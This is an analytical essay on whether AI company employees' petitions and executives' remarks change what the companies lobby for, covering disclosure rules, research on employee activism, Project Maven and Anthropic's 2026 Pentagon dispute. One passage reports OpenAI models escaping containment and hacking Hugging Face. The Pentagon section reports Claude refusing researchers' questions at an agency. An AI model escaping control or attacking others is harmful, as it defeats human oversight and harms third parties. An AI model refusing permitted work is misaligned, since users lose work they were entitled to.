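# Do staff statements and executive endorsements change what AI companies lobby for?

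## Staff statements, executive endorsements and company positions

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their employees often comment publicly on how governments should treat the technology they build. They sign open letters, post on social media, donate to election campaigns and sometimes resign in protest. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them backed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The companies' chief executives sometimes express the same views. But other people lobby legislators on the companies' behalf, and they may ask for something different.

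Suppose a researcher at an AI company signs a letter calling for slower AI development, and her chief executive remarks that he agrees. A week later, the company's lobbyist meets a senator to discuss a bill. The lobbyist is paid to speak for the company. The researcher's letter is a staff statement, which current employees make in public without speaking for the company. The chief executive's remark is harder to classify. He has the authority to commit the company, but a remark alone does not do so, and he can later say he was speaking for himself.

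In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that employees may donate to and advise campaigns in a personal capacity, and that when they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI". This applied even to its president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them).

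### Five levels of commitment

Commitment can range from a passing comment to spending money to change a law, and it helps to divide this range into five levels.

1. An executive's remark. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an employee meeting that the company was willing to slow development alongside rival labs. Two people who attended described the remark in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.
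2. An executive's signature, which ties a name to a fixed text. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
3. A company statement, meaning words issued in the company's own name. OpenAI's June 2026 post, with its declaration that no outside political group represents the company's views, is one.
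4. A formal position, meaning a written company stance on a named bill, rule or treaty proposal. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois approach to AI regulation, which includes mandatory third-party audits, belongs here; Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* covers it.
5. Lobbying or spending. Lobbying is direct contact with officials or legislators to influence a law or decision, and it includes supplying them with draft text. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it gave a small number of congressional offices a draft federal AI safety bill.

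A tacit endorsement is a favourable remark or signature that the company has not adopted as its own position. It commits the company to little. Altman's remark was conditional on what his rivals did, and the 2023 statement did not name a bill or any duty that signatories would have to accept. It is easier to hold a company to a formal position, because anyone can compare that position with the bill.

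The levels rank how firmly a company has committed itself, not how strict a policy it wants, so a draft bill can easily be less strict than a chief executive's essay. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, acknowledged a gap of this kind. He wrote that some ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Companies also don't have to move through the levels in order. Anthropic's draft, for example, reached congressional offices before the public had seen any of it.

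Some cases will remain borderline. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on June 3 opens with five principles, including "resilience" and "universal prosperity". Such principles are a company statement and become a formal position only when the company uses them to support or oppose a particular bill.

Many staff campaigns target a company's contracts, its charter (the document that fixes its purpose and who controls it) or its internal rules, rather than legislation. In one contract dispute, Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which a former OpenAI employee announced in September 2026, wants to help workers hold companies to their existing safety commitments. A company can grant demands like these on its own authority, and can usually reverse its decision the same way. Such concessions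 are separate from changes in lobbying, and neither is strong evidence of the other, because a firm could drop a contract at its employees' request and continue lobbying exactly as before.

### Who sets a company's position

Policy staff are mainly responsible for turning a view into a company position. At OpenAI, Chris Lehane runs the policy department, which is called global affairs. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes him as a longtime Democratic operative who worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb resist local housing regulation and set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports three senior hires for state policy, including Jessica Schumer, a former chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, who will cover the Northeast.

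The chief executive can overrule the policy staff, and other senior managers take part. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of the June 1 post on political advocacy, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him, so in principle it has the final say, but management ordinarily writes letters on state bills. Lawyers also matter more than their low profile suggests. Two people told the New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with each other to pause development. A chief executive may sincerely favour a joint slowdown, but counsel may tell him he cannot promise one.

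Researchers have no formal place in this chain, but the best of them are scarce. Curi reports that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep top research talent. Wiblin similarly argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies are scared that staff will come to see them as the bad guys and that hiring will suffer. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so he may overstate how well it has worked, but the mechanism is plausible.

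### Channels of influence and what the law makes public

OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists direct lobbying, memberships in outside organisations, political action committees and 501(c)(4) organisations (advocacy nonprofits named after a section of the US tax code) among the company's policy channels. Companies also write letters on bills and answer government consultations. Lehane (2025), for example, sent OpenAI's proposals for a national AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in a document marked for public release.

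OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and had no employee-funded committee. In a CNN interview that KION carried, Lehane said this was because the company wants to keep control of its political spending.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 governs federal lobbying. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, defines a lobbyist as someone paid by a client who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Preparation and background research count towards the 20 percent. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside lobbying firm must register if it earns more than $3,500 a quarter from the client.

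The lobbyist who met the senator would almost certainly pass this test, but her chief executive probably would not. Twenty percent of a quarter is about thirteen working days, so he could see several senators in a month without being listed as one of the company's lobbyists.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, shows that the company lobbied on AI and roughly how much it spent, but not what it asked for. OpenAI reported $890,000 in expenses and named four lobbyists, who had contacted the Senate, the House, the White House and the Departments of Commerce and Labor. Under "specific lobbying issues", the company entered phrases such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright", with no bill numbers or positions.

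| Channel | What US federal rules make public | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbyists | Names, spending, topics, chambers and agencies, every quarter | The position they argued for |
| Letters and draft bills for legislators | The lobbying behind them, as part of the quarterly report | The text itself |
| Trade associations | The association's own lobbying reports | The names of members that only pay dues |
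| Super PACs | Donors and spending, through the Federal Election Commission | The original source of money that came through a nonprofit |
| Advocacy nonprofits | Their own federal lobbying, above the thresholds | The names of most donors |
| Appeals to the public to contact legislators | Generally nothing | Sponsors and cost |

A trade association must name any member company that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to its lobbying and actively helps plan or supervise it. Under the guidance, paying dues or attending a general meeting counts as passive. Appeals to the public, known as grassroots lobbying, are generally unregulated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*.

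The federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states, which have their own lobbying laws. This gap is growing because Lehane has adopted a plan he calls "reverse federalism", in which OpenAI tries to set national policy by lobbying state by state while Congress is deadlocked. The reports also leave out Europe, where OpenAI and Anthropic were both increasing their lobbying by April 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

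The reports lobbyists file seem fairly reliable. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, examined a random sample of 101 quarterly reports. It estimated that for 94 percent of all such reports, lobbyists could document the income or expenses, and for 80 percent they could document the names of everyone who lobbied. But the law does not require GAO to look for organisations that never registered, or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place, so these figures are little help in judging how much lobbying goes unreported.

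### Testing whether staff caused a change

A company that changes its position after a staff campaign may have done so for other reasons. OpenAI's June 2026 post is one example. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites an employee who said that, at a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. OpenAI published the post shortly afterwards.

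The timing is therefore consistent with staff influence, but it doesn't prove it, because other events that month could also have led the company to take its position. Timing is more useful for ruling out staff influence, since the letter can't have caused a position the company had settled before it arrived.

A close match between what staff request and what the company does is stronger evidence that staff influenced the company. The match is close in this case, since employees asked for a clarification and the company published one on exactly that subject. It was much looser in September 2026, when some AI workers urged executives to pause development and Altman offered to slow down if rivals did too. Specific requests are the most informative, because if staff ask for "regulation" and the company backs some regulation, the match is almost no evidence of influence.

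Documents that record the decision-makers' reasons are the best evidence, and the scarcest. Lovely obtained a set of internal OpenAI Slack messages, which are stronger evidence than anyone's later recollection. Even so, leakers choose what to leak, and an executive writing to unhappy employees has a strong incentive to tell them that they were heard. People also tend to flatter themselves in later accounts. Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A company spokesperson told her that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its positions, though both accounts could be true.

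The remaining test is to compare companies. If OpenAI's staff protest, Meta's stay quiet, and both companies adopt the same position, staff pressure was probably not needed. If only OpenAI adopts it, the case for staff influence is stronger. I don't expect this test to settle much on its own, because there are few frontier companies and they differ in many other ways, but it guards against crediting employees with a shift that happened across the whole industry.

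Such industry-wide shifts have several possible causes. Safety incidents are the hardest to separate from staff pressure, because they also create it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, but their executives and legislators had read the same news. The incident may have changed a company's policy through staff pressure, or executives may have acted without it.

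Public opinion could produce the same result without employees' help. Amba Kak, who co-directs an institute that advocates AI regulation, argues in the AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear has made it untenable for chief executives to oppose every rule, so each now tries to steer regulation. Outside critics can also move a company quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would revise its draft bill after safety advocates attacked the leaked text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Some employees may have objected too, but the public anger looks sufficient to explain the announcement.

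Governments also make demands of AI companies. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. This gives a company a direct reason to include pre-emption, the removal of states' power to make or enforce their own rules, in a draft. Governments are also customers and can punish companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* (2026), the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

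Competition can make AI companies more or less willing to accept regulation. Chinese start-ups with strong models give American companies a reason to resist anything that slows them down, but a company may find a rule that binds every competitor easier to accept than restraining itself alone. Planned share offerings could also have mixed effects. Anthropic and OpenAI both intend to go public within about a year of September 2026, and investors may well prefer one predictable federal law to a dozen state laws. That would push a company towards supporting legislation, as many of its employees want, but away from the strictest clauses in it.

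## Studies of staff influence on corporate politics

Most research on employee pressure concerns industries other than AI and causes other than regulation, but the theory behind it is general. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers take a complaint more seriously when they think the person making it might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

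The political economist David Baron later used the term "private politics" for campaigns that put pressure directly on a company instead of going through government. A staff petition against a contract is a simple example, because it succeeds as soon as management gives in. A petition asking the company to support a bill succeeds only if management changes its position, its lobbyists argue for the new one, and legislators vote for the bill. Staff have leverage over management, but they usually can't see what the lobbyists do.

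### When staff should have power

A little arithmetic shows when a company should give in. Suppose n employees object to its position, each has a probability p of leaving if it refuses, and each departure costs it r. Let c be the cost of conceding, as the company's leaders see it. A company that weighs only these costs should concede when

n × p × r > c

Staff who are hard to replace make r larger. If rivals would hire them, these staff risk little by leaving, which raises p. It also raises r, because a competitor would gain the staff the company loses. Acting together increases n. Leaders who share their employees' values see less to lose in agreeing with them, which lowers c.

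Suppose 50 researchers sign a letter supporting a state bill that their company opposes. If each has a 10 percent chance of leaving over the company's opposition, and each departure would cost $20 million, continuing to oppose the bill has an expected cost of $100 million. The company should support the bill if it would cost $30 million in audits, but should keep opposing it and accept the departures if it would delay a product worth $1 billion.

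An executive might offer a tacit endorsement under the same numbers because a favourable remark costs almost nothing. If it reassures the researchers enough to cut their chance of leaving from 10 percent to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and the company no longer has a reason to support even the $30 million bill. An executive's remark can therefore replace a formal position as well as lead to one.

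This crude model leaves out the poor work of demoralised staff who stay and the encouragement that one concession gives to the next campaign.

### Do AI researchers have this leverage?

Curi argues that the best AI researchers can influence their companies' politics. She points to their very high pay and to favourable vesting schedules, which let them own their shares sooner and so give up less if they leave. Companies also let researchers post freely on X, so they can easily object in public. In her view, any deal a company makes with the Trump administration, a rival or a foreign government must now satisfy its top scientists as well. Her examples include Brockman's decision to scrap a further $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

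A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. This is some evidence from outside the company that researchers influenced it, although the source may have disliked OpenAI's new positions and wanted someone to blame. A White House official, by contrast, called the company an incredible partner.

Other sources, close to the companies, gave Curi a competing explanation, similar to Amba Kak's, that executives had adapted to the political backlash and were trying to shape rules they could not prevent. Under this explanation, executives would have changed their positions even if no researcher had complained.

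The two explanations predict different behavior. A company that is following its staff should accept the strict provisions they ask for, while one that is managing a backlash should endorse a bill and try to soften it. A backlash can also make staff more effective. If a bill is likely to pass, a company gains little by opposing it, so c falls, and a petition that would have failed two years earlier may succeed with the same number of signatures.

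Wiblin calls the record of holding AI companies to account "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort involved. But Anthropic promoted its draft federal bill privately, which he says made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. Employees can't threaten to resign over a lobbying position they have never heard of, so they probably have less leverage over lobbying than over a product or a public contract.

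### Employee donors and company PACs

Employees who dislike a company's politics can also stop donating to its political action committee (PAC). An ordinary corporate PAC, unlike a super PAC, can give directly to candidates, but it relies on voluntary donations from people connected with the company, such as its employees. Many of these PACs give to both parties to gain access to whoever holds power. In *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities*, Li (2018) studied what happens when PACs support politicians whom their donors oppose.

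Li compared Republican and Democratic donors to the same PAC as its split between the parties changed between elections. The data included 270,031 donors who had also given to a party or its candidates. Donors gave less readily when the PAC favoured the other party. Li then surveyed corporate PAC donors and found that they knew how their committees divided the money. Li also reproduced the effect on giving in an experiment.

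The online appendix to *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* lets readers judge the size of the effect. On average, a donor had a 15.3 percent chance of making a recorded donation to the PAC in a given election cycle. If a PAC switched from giving only to Democrats to giving only to Republicans, its loyal Republican donors' chance of donating would rise by about 7.7 percentage points relative to that of its loyal Democratic donors. A more realistic ten-point shift in the PAC's split between the parties would change the gap by less than one point. Another method roughly doubled the estimate, but Li's checks suggested that the two groups of donors were already following different trends under that method, so I would rely on the smaller figure.

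When employees quietly stop donating to their company's PAC, it usually has less to give politicians, because the typical PAC spent 98.6 percent of what it raised. Li's model implies that a PAC should compromise by leaning further towards its donors' party than it would if it sought only access. But the evidence covers only donors withdrawing, and the compromise remains a prediction.

A match between staff and company donations also does not show which influenced the other. Stuckatz (2021), in *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, linked employee and PAC donations at 12,737 US public companies between 2003 and 2018. He found that 16.7 percent of employee donations went to candidates the employer's PAC also supported. Employees may copy the company, the company may donate to please its employees, or both may support the same local incumbent.

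### LGBT employee groups

Studies of LGBT employee groups come closer to the kind of pressure that AI staff exert. In *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure*, Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) studied why employees organise by looking at the formation of LGBT groups in Fortune 500 companies between 1985 and 2005, when joining one was risky. They treated the chief executive's political leanings as a signal to employees of how the company might respond, and found that employees were more likely to form a group under a liberal chief executive. The chief executive's ideology mattered more when he was powerful, when the workplace was conservative and when the movement was young.

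If staff protest mainly when they expect to win, successful protests are hard to interpret. A sympathetic chief executive may explain both why employees dared to protest and why the company agreed. Comparing successful protests with failed ones would then exaggerate what protest can achieve at a company with hostile leaders.

UConn Today's *LGBT Advocacy Within Companies Works* reports research led by the sociologist Mary Bernstein, who found that activism by organised employees often changed a company's social policies, even before governments required the change.

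For *Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism?*, Maks-Solomon and Drewry (2020) gathered every public statement in support of LGBT rights by the 500 largest publicly traded US corporations from 2011 to 2017. In companies with highly educated workforces, having an LGBT employee group was associated with more public support for LGBT rights, and they concluded that market, political and social forces could not fully explain this. They describe employee groups as persuading management, partly with arguments about the market. However, their analysis was exploratory and observational, so employee groups may have flourished at companies that were already sympathetic.

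A later study suggests that employees alone rarely persuade a company to take a political stand. Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism?* (2025) describes how Anna McKean and Brayden King tracked 1,328 US public companies through four letter campaigns in 2016 and 2017. One letter opposed North Carolina's "bathroom bill", which required people to use the restroom matching the sex on their birth certificate. The others supported the Paris climate agreement, a lawsuit against President Trump's travel ban, and protection for immigrants who had arrived as children. Only 118 of the companies signed any of the letters.

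McKean and King estimated the political leanings of employees and managers from federal donation records. Companies were 14 percent more likely to sign when top managers and employees both leaned liberal. Liberal employees alone did not raise the likelihood, and neither did a liberal chief executive or a liberal top management team alone. A liberal chief executive with liberal employees was not enough if the rest of the top team disagreed. Just under 9 percent of all the companies signed, so if the 14 percent is relative to that rate, about ten companies in a hundred would sign instead of nine.

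The effect is small, and King says the study cannot establish that shared ideology caused the signatures. But it is directly relevant to companies' formal positions, since the companies were writing to elected officials and at least one letter opposed a named law. The results give little reason to expect an AI company to follow a chief executive who agrees with the researchers when its policy, legal and finance chiefs do not.

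### When the chief executive speaks

A chief executive's public statements may not show what he believes. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* finds that chief executives who had mostly donated to Republicans made statements on social issues that leaned Democratic, and examines whether they were catering to consumers. An AI executive could similarly cater to researchers he wants to keep.

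A chief executive who takes a political stance may well have something to gain. Wowak, Busenbark and Hambrick studied a letter in which nearly 100 chief executives of public companies opposed North Carolina's "bathroom bill". According to Notre Dame Business, they compared 74 companies whose chief executives signed with 251 whose chief executives were invited but declined. They said in *Study examines 'bathroom bill' to reveal implications of CEO sociopolitical activism* (2022) that employees could feel more strongly connected to a company when its chief executive took a stance they agreed with. They also found an effect on employees' political behaviour outside work.

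That last result complicates claims about staff pressure, because executives can also influence their employees. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. When their employees later signed letters about the same danger, some may have been following their leaders.

Burbano (2021) found less benefit in companies speaking out. In a field experiment, she hired workers through an online labour platform and randomly told some that the company supported gender-neutral bathrooms, told others that it opposed them, and told the rest nothing. Columbia Business School reports that she tracked the quality of their work and their willingness to do extra work. Workers who disagreed with the company became less motivated, while those who agreed showed no significant gain. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of signers and non-signers.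 But people doing a short online job have little attachment to the employer, so the lack of a benefit may not hold for a researcher who has spent years at one company.

An executive might still matter by persuading the public, even if his company never adopts his view. The World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016) describes a test in which Chatterji and Toffel asked people about an Indiana religious freedom law that critics said would permit discrimination against gay people. About half of those who heard no criticism supported the law. Support fell to about 40 percent among those who read the criticism, whether or not the researchers attributed it to Cook. The argument itself seems to have lowered support, and Cook's name had no measurable additional effect. In a related test, chief executives' support for action on climate change had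 no effect on opinion.

Legislators were harder to persuade. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* (Poliquin and Hou, 2023) describes two experiments with 514 elected local officials in the United States. In one, the researchers told a random group that Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of more than 100 companies, supported two specific police reforms. On average, this did not change the officials' support for those reforms at all, with a small margin of error of 0.18 either way on a five-point scale.

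In the other experiment, Poliquin and Hou asked officials to imagine a company that wanted to open a facility in their area. When the description added that its chief executive had taken positions most local people found objectionable, officials' willingness to meet him privately fell by 1.11 points out of five. Among officials who liked big business, the average dropped from 4.3 to 3.0. The researchers did not test popular positions, so the result doesn't show that politicians punish every outspoken executive. Because the public is worried about AI, an executive who asks for regulation may be taking a popular position.

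### Studies of AI and tech workers

Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied the bargaining argument to AI researchers before the current contest over legislation. He surveyed six years of campaigns and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce AI talent. In the terms used above, the culture raises n and the shortage raises r. Belfield thought the prospects for future activism were uncertain because either advantage could fade. For example, researchers would become easier to replace if AI systems took over much of the research.

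*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, 2022) examines a decade of worker activism over AI and why workers thought they should have a say. Some were subject to the systems themselves, some claimed control over what their labour produced, and some knew in detail how the systems worked. Detailed knowledge seems the most useful of these in a dispute over a bill, because a researcher may know things about a model that the company's lobbyist does not.

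In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), William Boag and colleagues characterised 150 documented collective actions by tech workers and examined several successful campaigns in more depth. Google employees' protest against Project Maven, a military contract, is a standard example in this literature.

These studies help explain how campaigns work, but they can't be used to estimate how often campaigns succeed, because they depend on actions that left a public record, such as a news report or an open letter. Suppose employees ran 100 campaigns and won 20. If journalists covered 15 of the wins and 25 of the 80 failures, a researcher relying on news reports would find a success rate of 38 percent (15 of 40), when the true rate was 20 percent.

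Counting only public disputes can also miss employees' influence. Suppose managers at the same companies privately granted another 30 requests before anybody wrote a letter. Employees would then have won 50 times out of 130, which is again about 38 percent, and the researcher's figure would be right by accident. This count also misses plans that managers dropped because they expected a protest. Nobody knows how large these groups are in AI, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. Curi and Wiblin, writing in 2026, face the same problem because both concentrate on disputes that became public.

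Maks-Solomon and Drewry avoided part of this problem by starting with companies instead of protests. Their 500 corporations included some where employees had no group and some where management stayed silent. A similar study of AI would record every frontier company's position on every major bill, whether or not its staff had spoken up. But there are only a handful of these companies, far too few for the statistics that McKean and King could use.

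### What carries over to AI companies

The main difference between these cases and AI is how much the company could lose by conceding. A retailer that signs a letter about LGBT rights may lose some customers, but it can go on selling the same goods. An AI safety law could delay an AI company's main product or require it to admit outside auditors. Employees' success in getting a public statement on a social issue is therefore weak evidence that they can change a company's lobbying on its own regulation. However, AI researchers are far more valuable to their employers than most workers in these studies were, which gives them more influence. I think the company's potential loss matters more than this influence when a bill would stop or delay a model, and less when it would mainly require paperwork.

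Quitting may also fail to help the policy an employee supports. A researcher can easily move to a rival, but if the rival lobbies for the same thing, her old employer loses a skilled worker and the bill she supports is no closer to passing. Many employees also own shares, so a law that reduced the company's value would cost them money. Some will support it anyway, but a company has reason to wonder how many would leave.

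The findings on chief executives apply only partly to AI companies. Poliquin and Hou studied police reform, on which a retail or airline executive has no special expertise. Legislators often ask executives for information about their own industries, so Altman or Amodei might persuade a senator about AI even though Business Roundtable failed to persuade a council member about policing. Their remarks could affect a bill even if their companies took no formal position.

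Li's mechanism depends on staff being able to withhold donations from a company PAC, so it hardly applies to OpenAI, which said in June 2026 that it had no employee-funded PAC. A super PAC can also replace hundreds of small donors with one rich one. None of these studies traced a staff demand to a private meeting with a legislator or to the text of a draft bill.

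## Staff campaigns over military contracts

Google's Project Maven and Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon are the best-known cases of AI company employees contesting military work. Employees made specific written requests in both cases, so we can compare what they asked for with what they got.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Google's role was to help find and flag images in thousands of hours of video for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don’t want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). The work became public in March 2018. The Washington Times (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter by 4 April. The total later reached about 4,000.

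The signatories asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel Maven and to write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018). They also answered the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, writing that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018).

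Google at first defended the contract, and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, did so at a companywide meeting. The company called the work "non-offensive", and a spokesman said most signatories had signed before hearing its explanation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* (Greig, 2018) reported that Google also said the technology would save lives and spare people tedious work. This defence has some merit, because software that flags an image for a human analyst doesn't fire a weapon, and better analysis might prevent a mistaken strike. But better analysis might also make more strikes easier to carry out, and the signatories objected to helping with surveillance that could end in deaths.

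About a dozen employees resigned in May, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Gizmodo, which broke the news, reported that she said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018) noted that the company promised not to build AI weapons but said it would go on working with the military. Casilli was among the academics who had signed a separate letter supporting the employees.

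| What staff asked for | What Google did in 2018 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Project Maven | Let the contract run out | Signed a new Pentagon contract in July 2025, worth up to $200 million |
| Never build warfare technology | Promised not to build AI weapons, but kept other military work | Dropped the promise in February 2025 |
| Publish and enforce the policy | Published it and enforced it internally | Rewrote it without needing anyone else's consent |

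The staff got most of their first request and part of their second. A dozen employees resigned, about one for every 330 signatures, so the resignations themselves can hardly have harmed Google much. Google more likely conceded because it feared further resignations or damage to its reputation and recruitment.

### How Google returned to defence work

Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, along with a related promise about surveillance. The weapons pledge had covered technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In a blog post at the time, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

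Five months later, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract to build prototype AI tools. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, many heavily redacted, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage", among other aims, for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI.

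Google staff continued to write letters. In February 2026, more than 100 of its AI employees asked Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, to rule out using Gemini, Google's AI model, for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder. In April, more than 560 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, published by ICT Business, reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers. Google was reportedly close to a classified deal at the time, and it went ahead with the deal. By September, The Intercept listed Google among the companies with agreements to run their tools on classified networks.

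Google could reverse the 2018 concession because the AI Principles were only company policy, which management had written and could rewrite. No customer, regulator or employee had a contractual right to enforce them. A clause in the company's charter would have been harder to remove, and a law harder still. Google kept its promise not to renew Maven, but that promise left it free to sign other contracts.

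Refusing had probably also become less attractive to Google. In the earlier inequality, n was smaller, since 560 signatures is about a seventh of the 2018 total. Staff also had less reason to leave (a lower p) once three of Google's main rivals had signed similar contracts, and in 2024 Google had dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins over an Israeli government contract. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had become more eager to buy AI, which raised c, the cost of refusing. This is an inference from the circumstances, since Google has not published its internal deliberations.

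### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts* (Zvi, 2026), it had built Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model for classified networks, and its own engineers were helping to deploy it. Zvi had not seen the contract but was confident that it prohibited certain uses.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both prohibitions from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

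Anthropic's case is that some lawful uses of AI are unsafe. Amodei has said that AI can combine scattered data, such as a person's location, finances and search history, into a full picture of their life, and that the law has not caught up. Fortune (2026) reports that legal experts have also questioned whether existing law covers large-scale analysis of data about Americans. If such analysis is legal, a contract that allows any lawful use allows it.

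The Pentagon answered that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses a technology it has bought. Officials also feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

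Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept she worried about companies gaining power over wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But that doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

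On 27 February President Trump punished Anthropic by banning its products across the government, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Anthropic's lawyers said a ban would cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. That is many times the $200 million ceiling on its contract.

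Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the judges disagreed about his motive. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one statute. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports her finding that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no link to the company's public advocacy.

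Other companies could draw different lessons from the two rulings. According to Lin, Anthropic's public criticism provoked the government, so a company might hope to avoid punishment by refusing a term quietly. The majority in the other ruling thought the refusal alone was enough to provoke the government.

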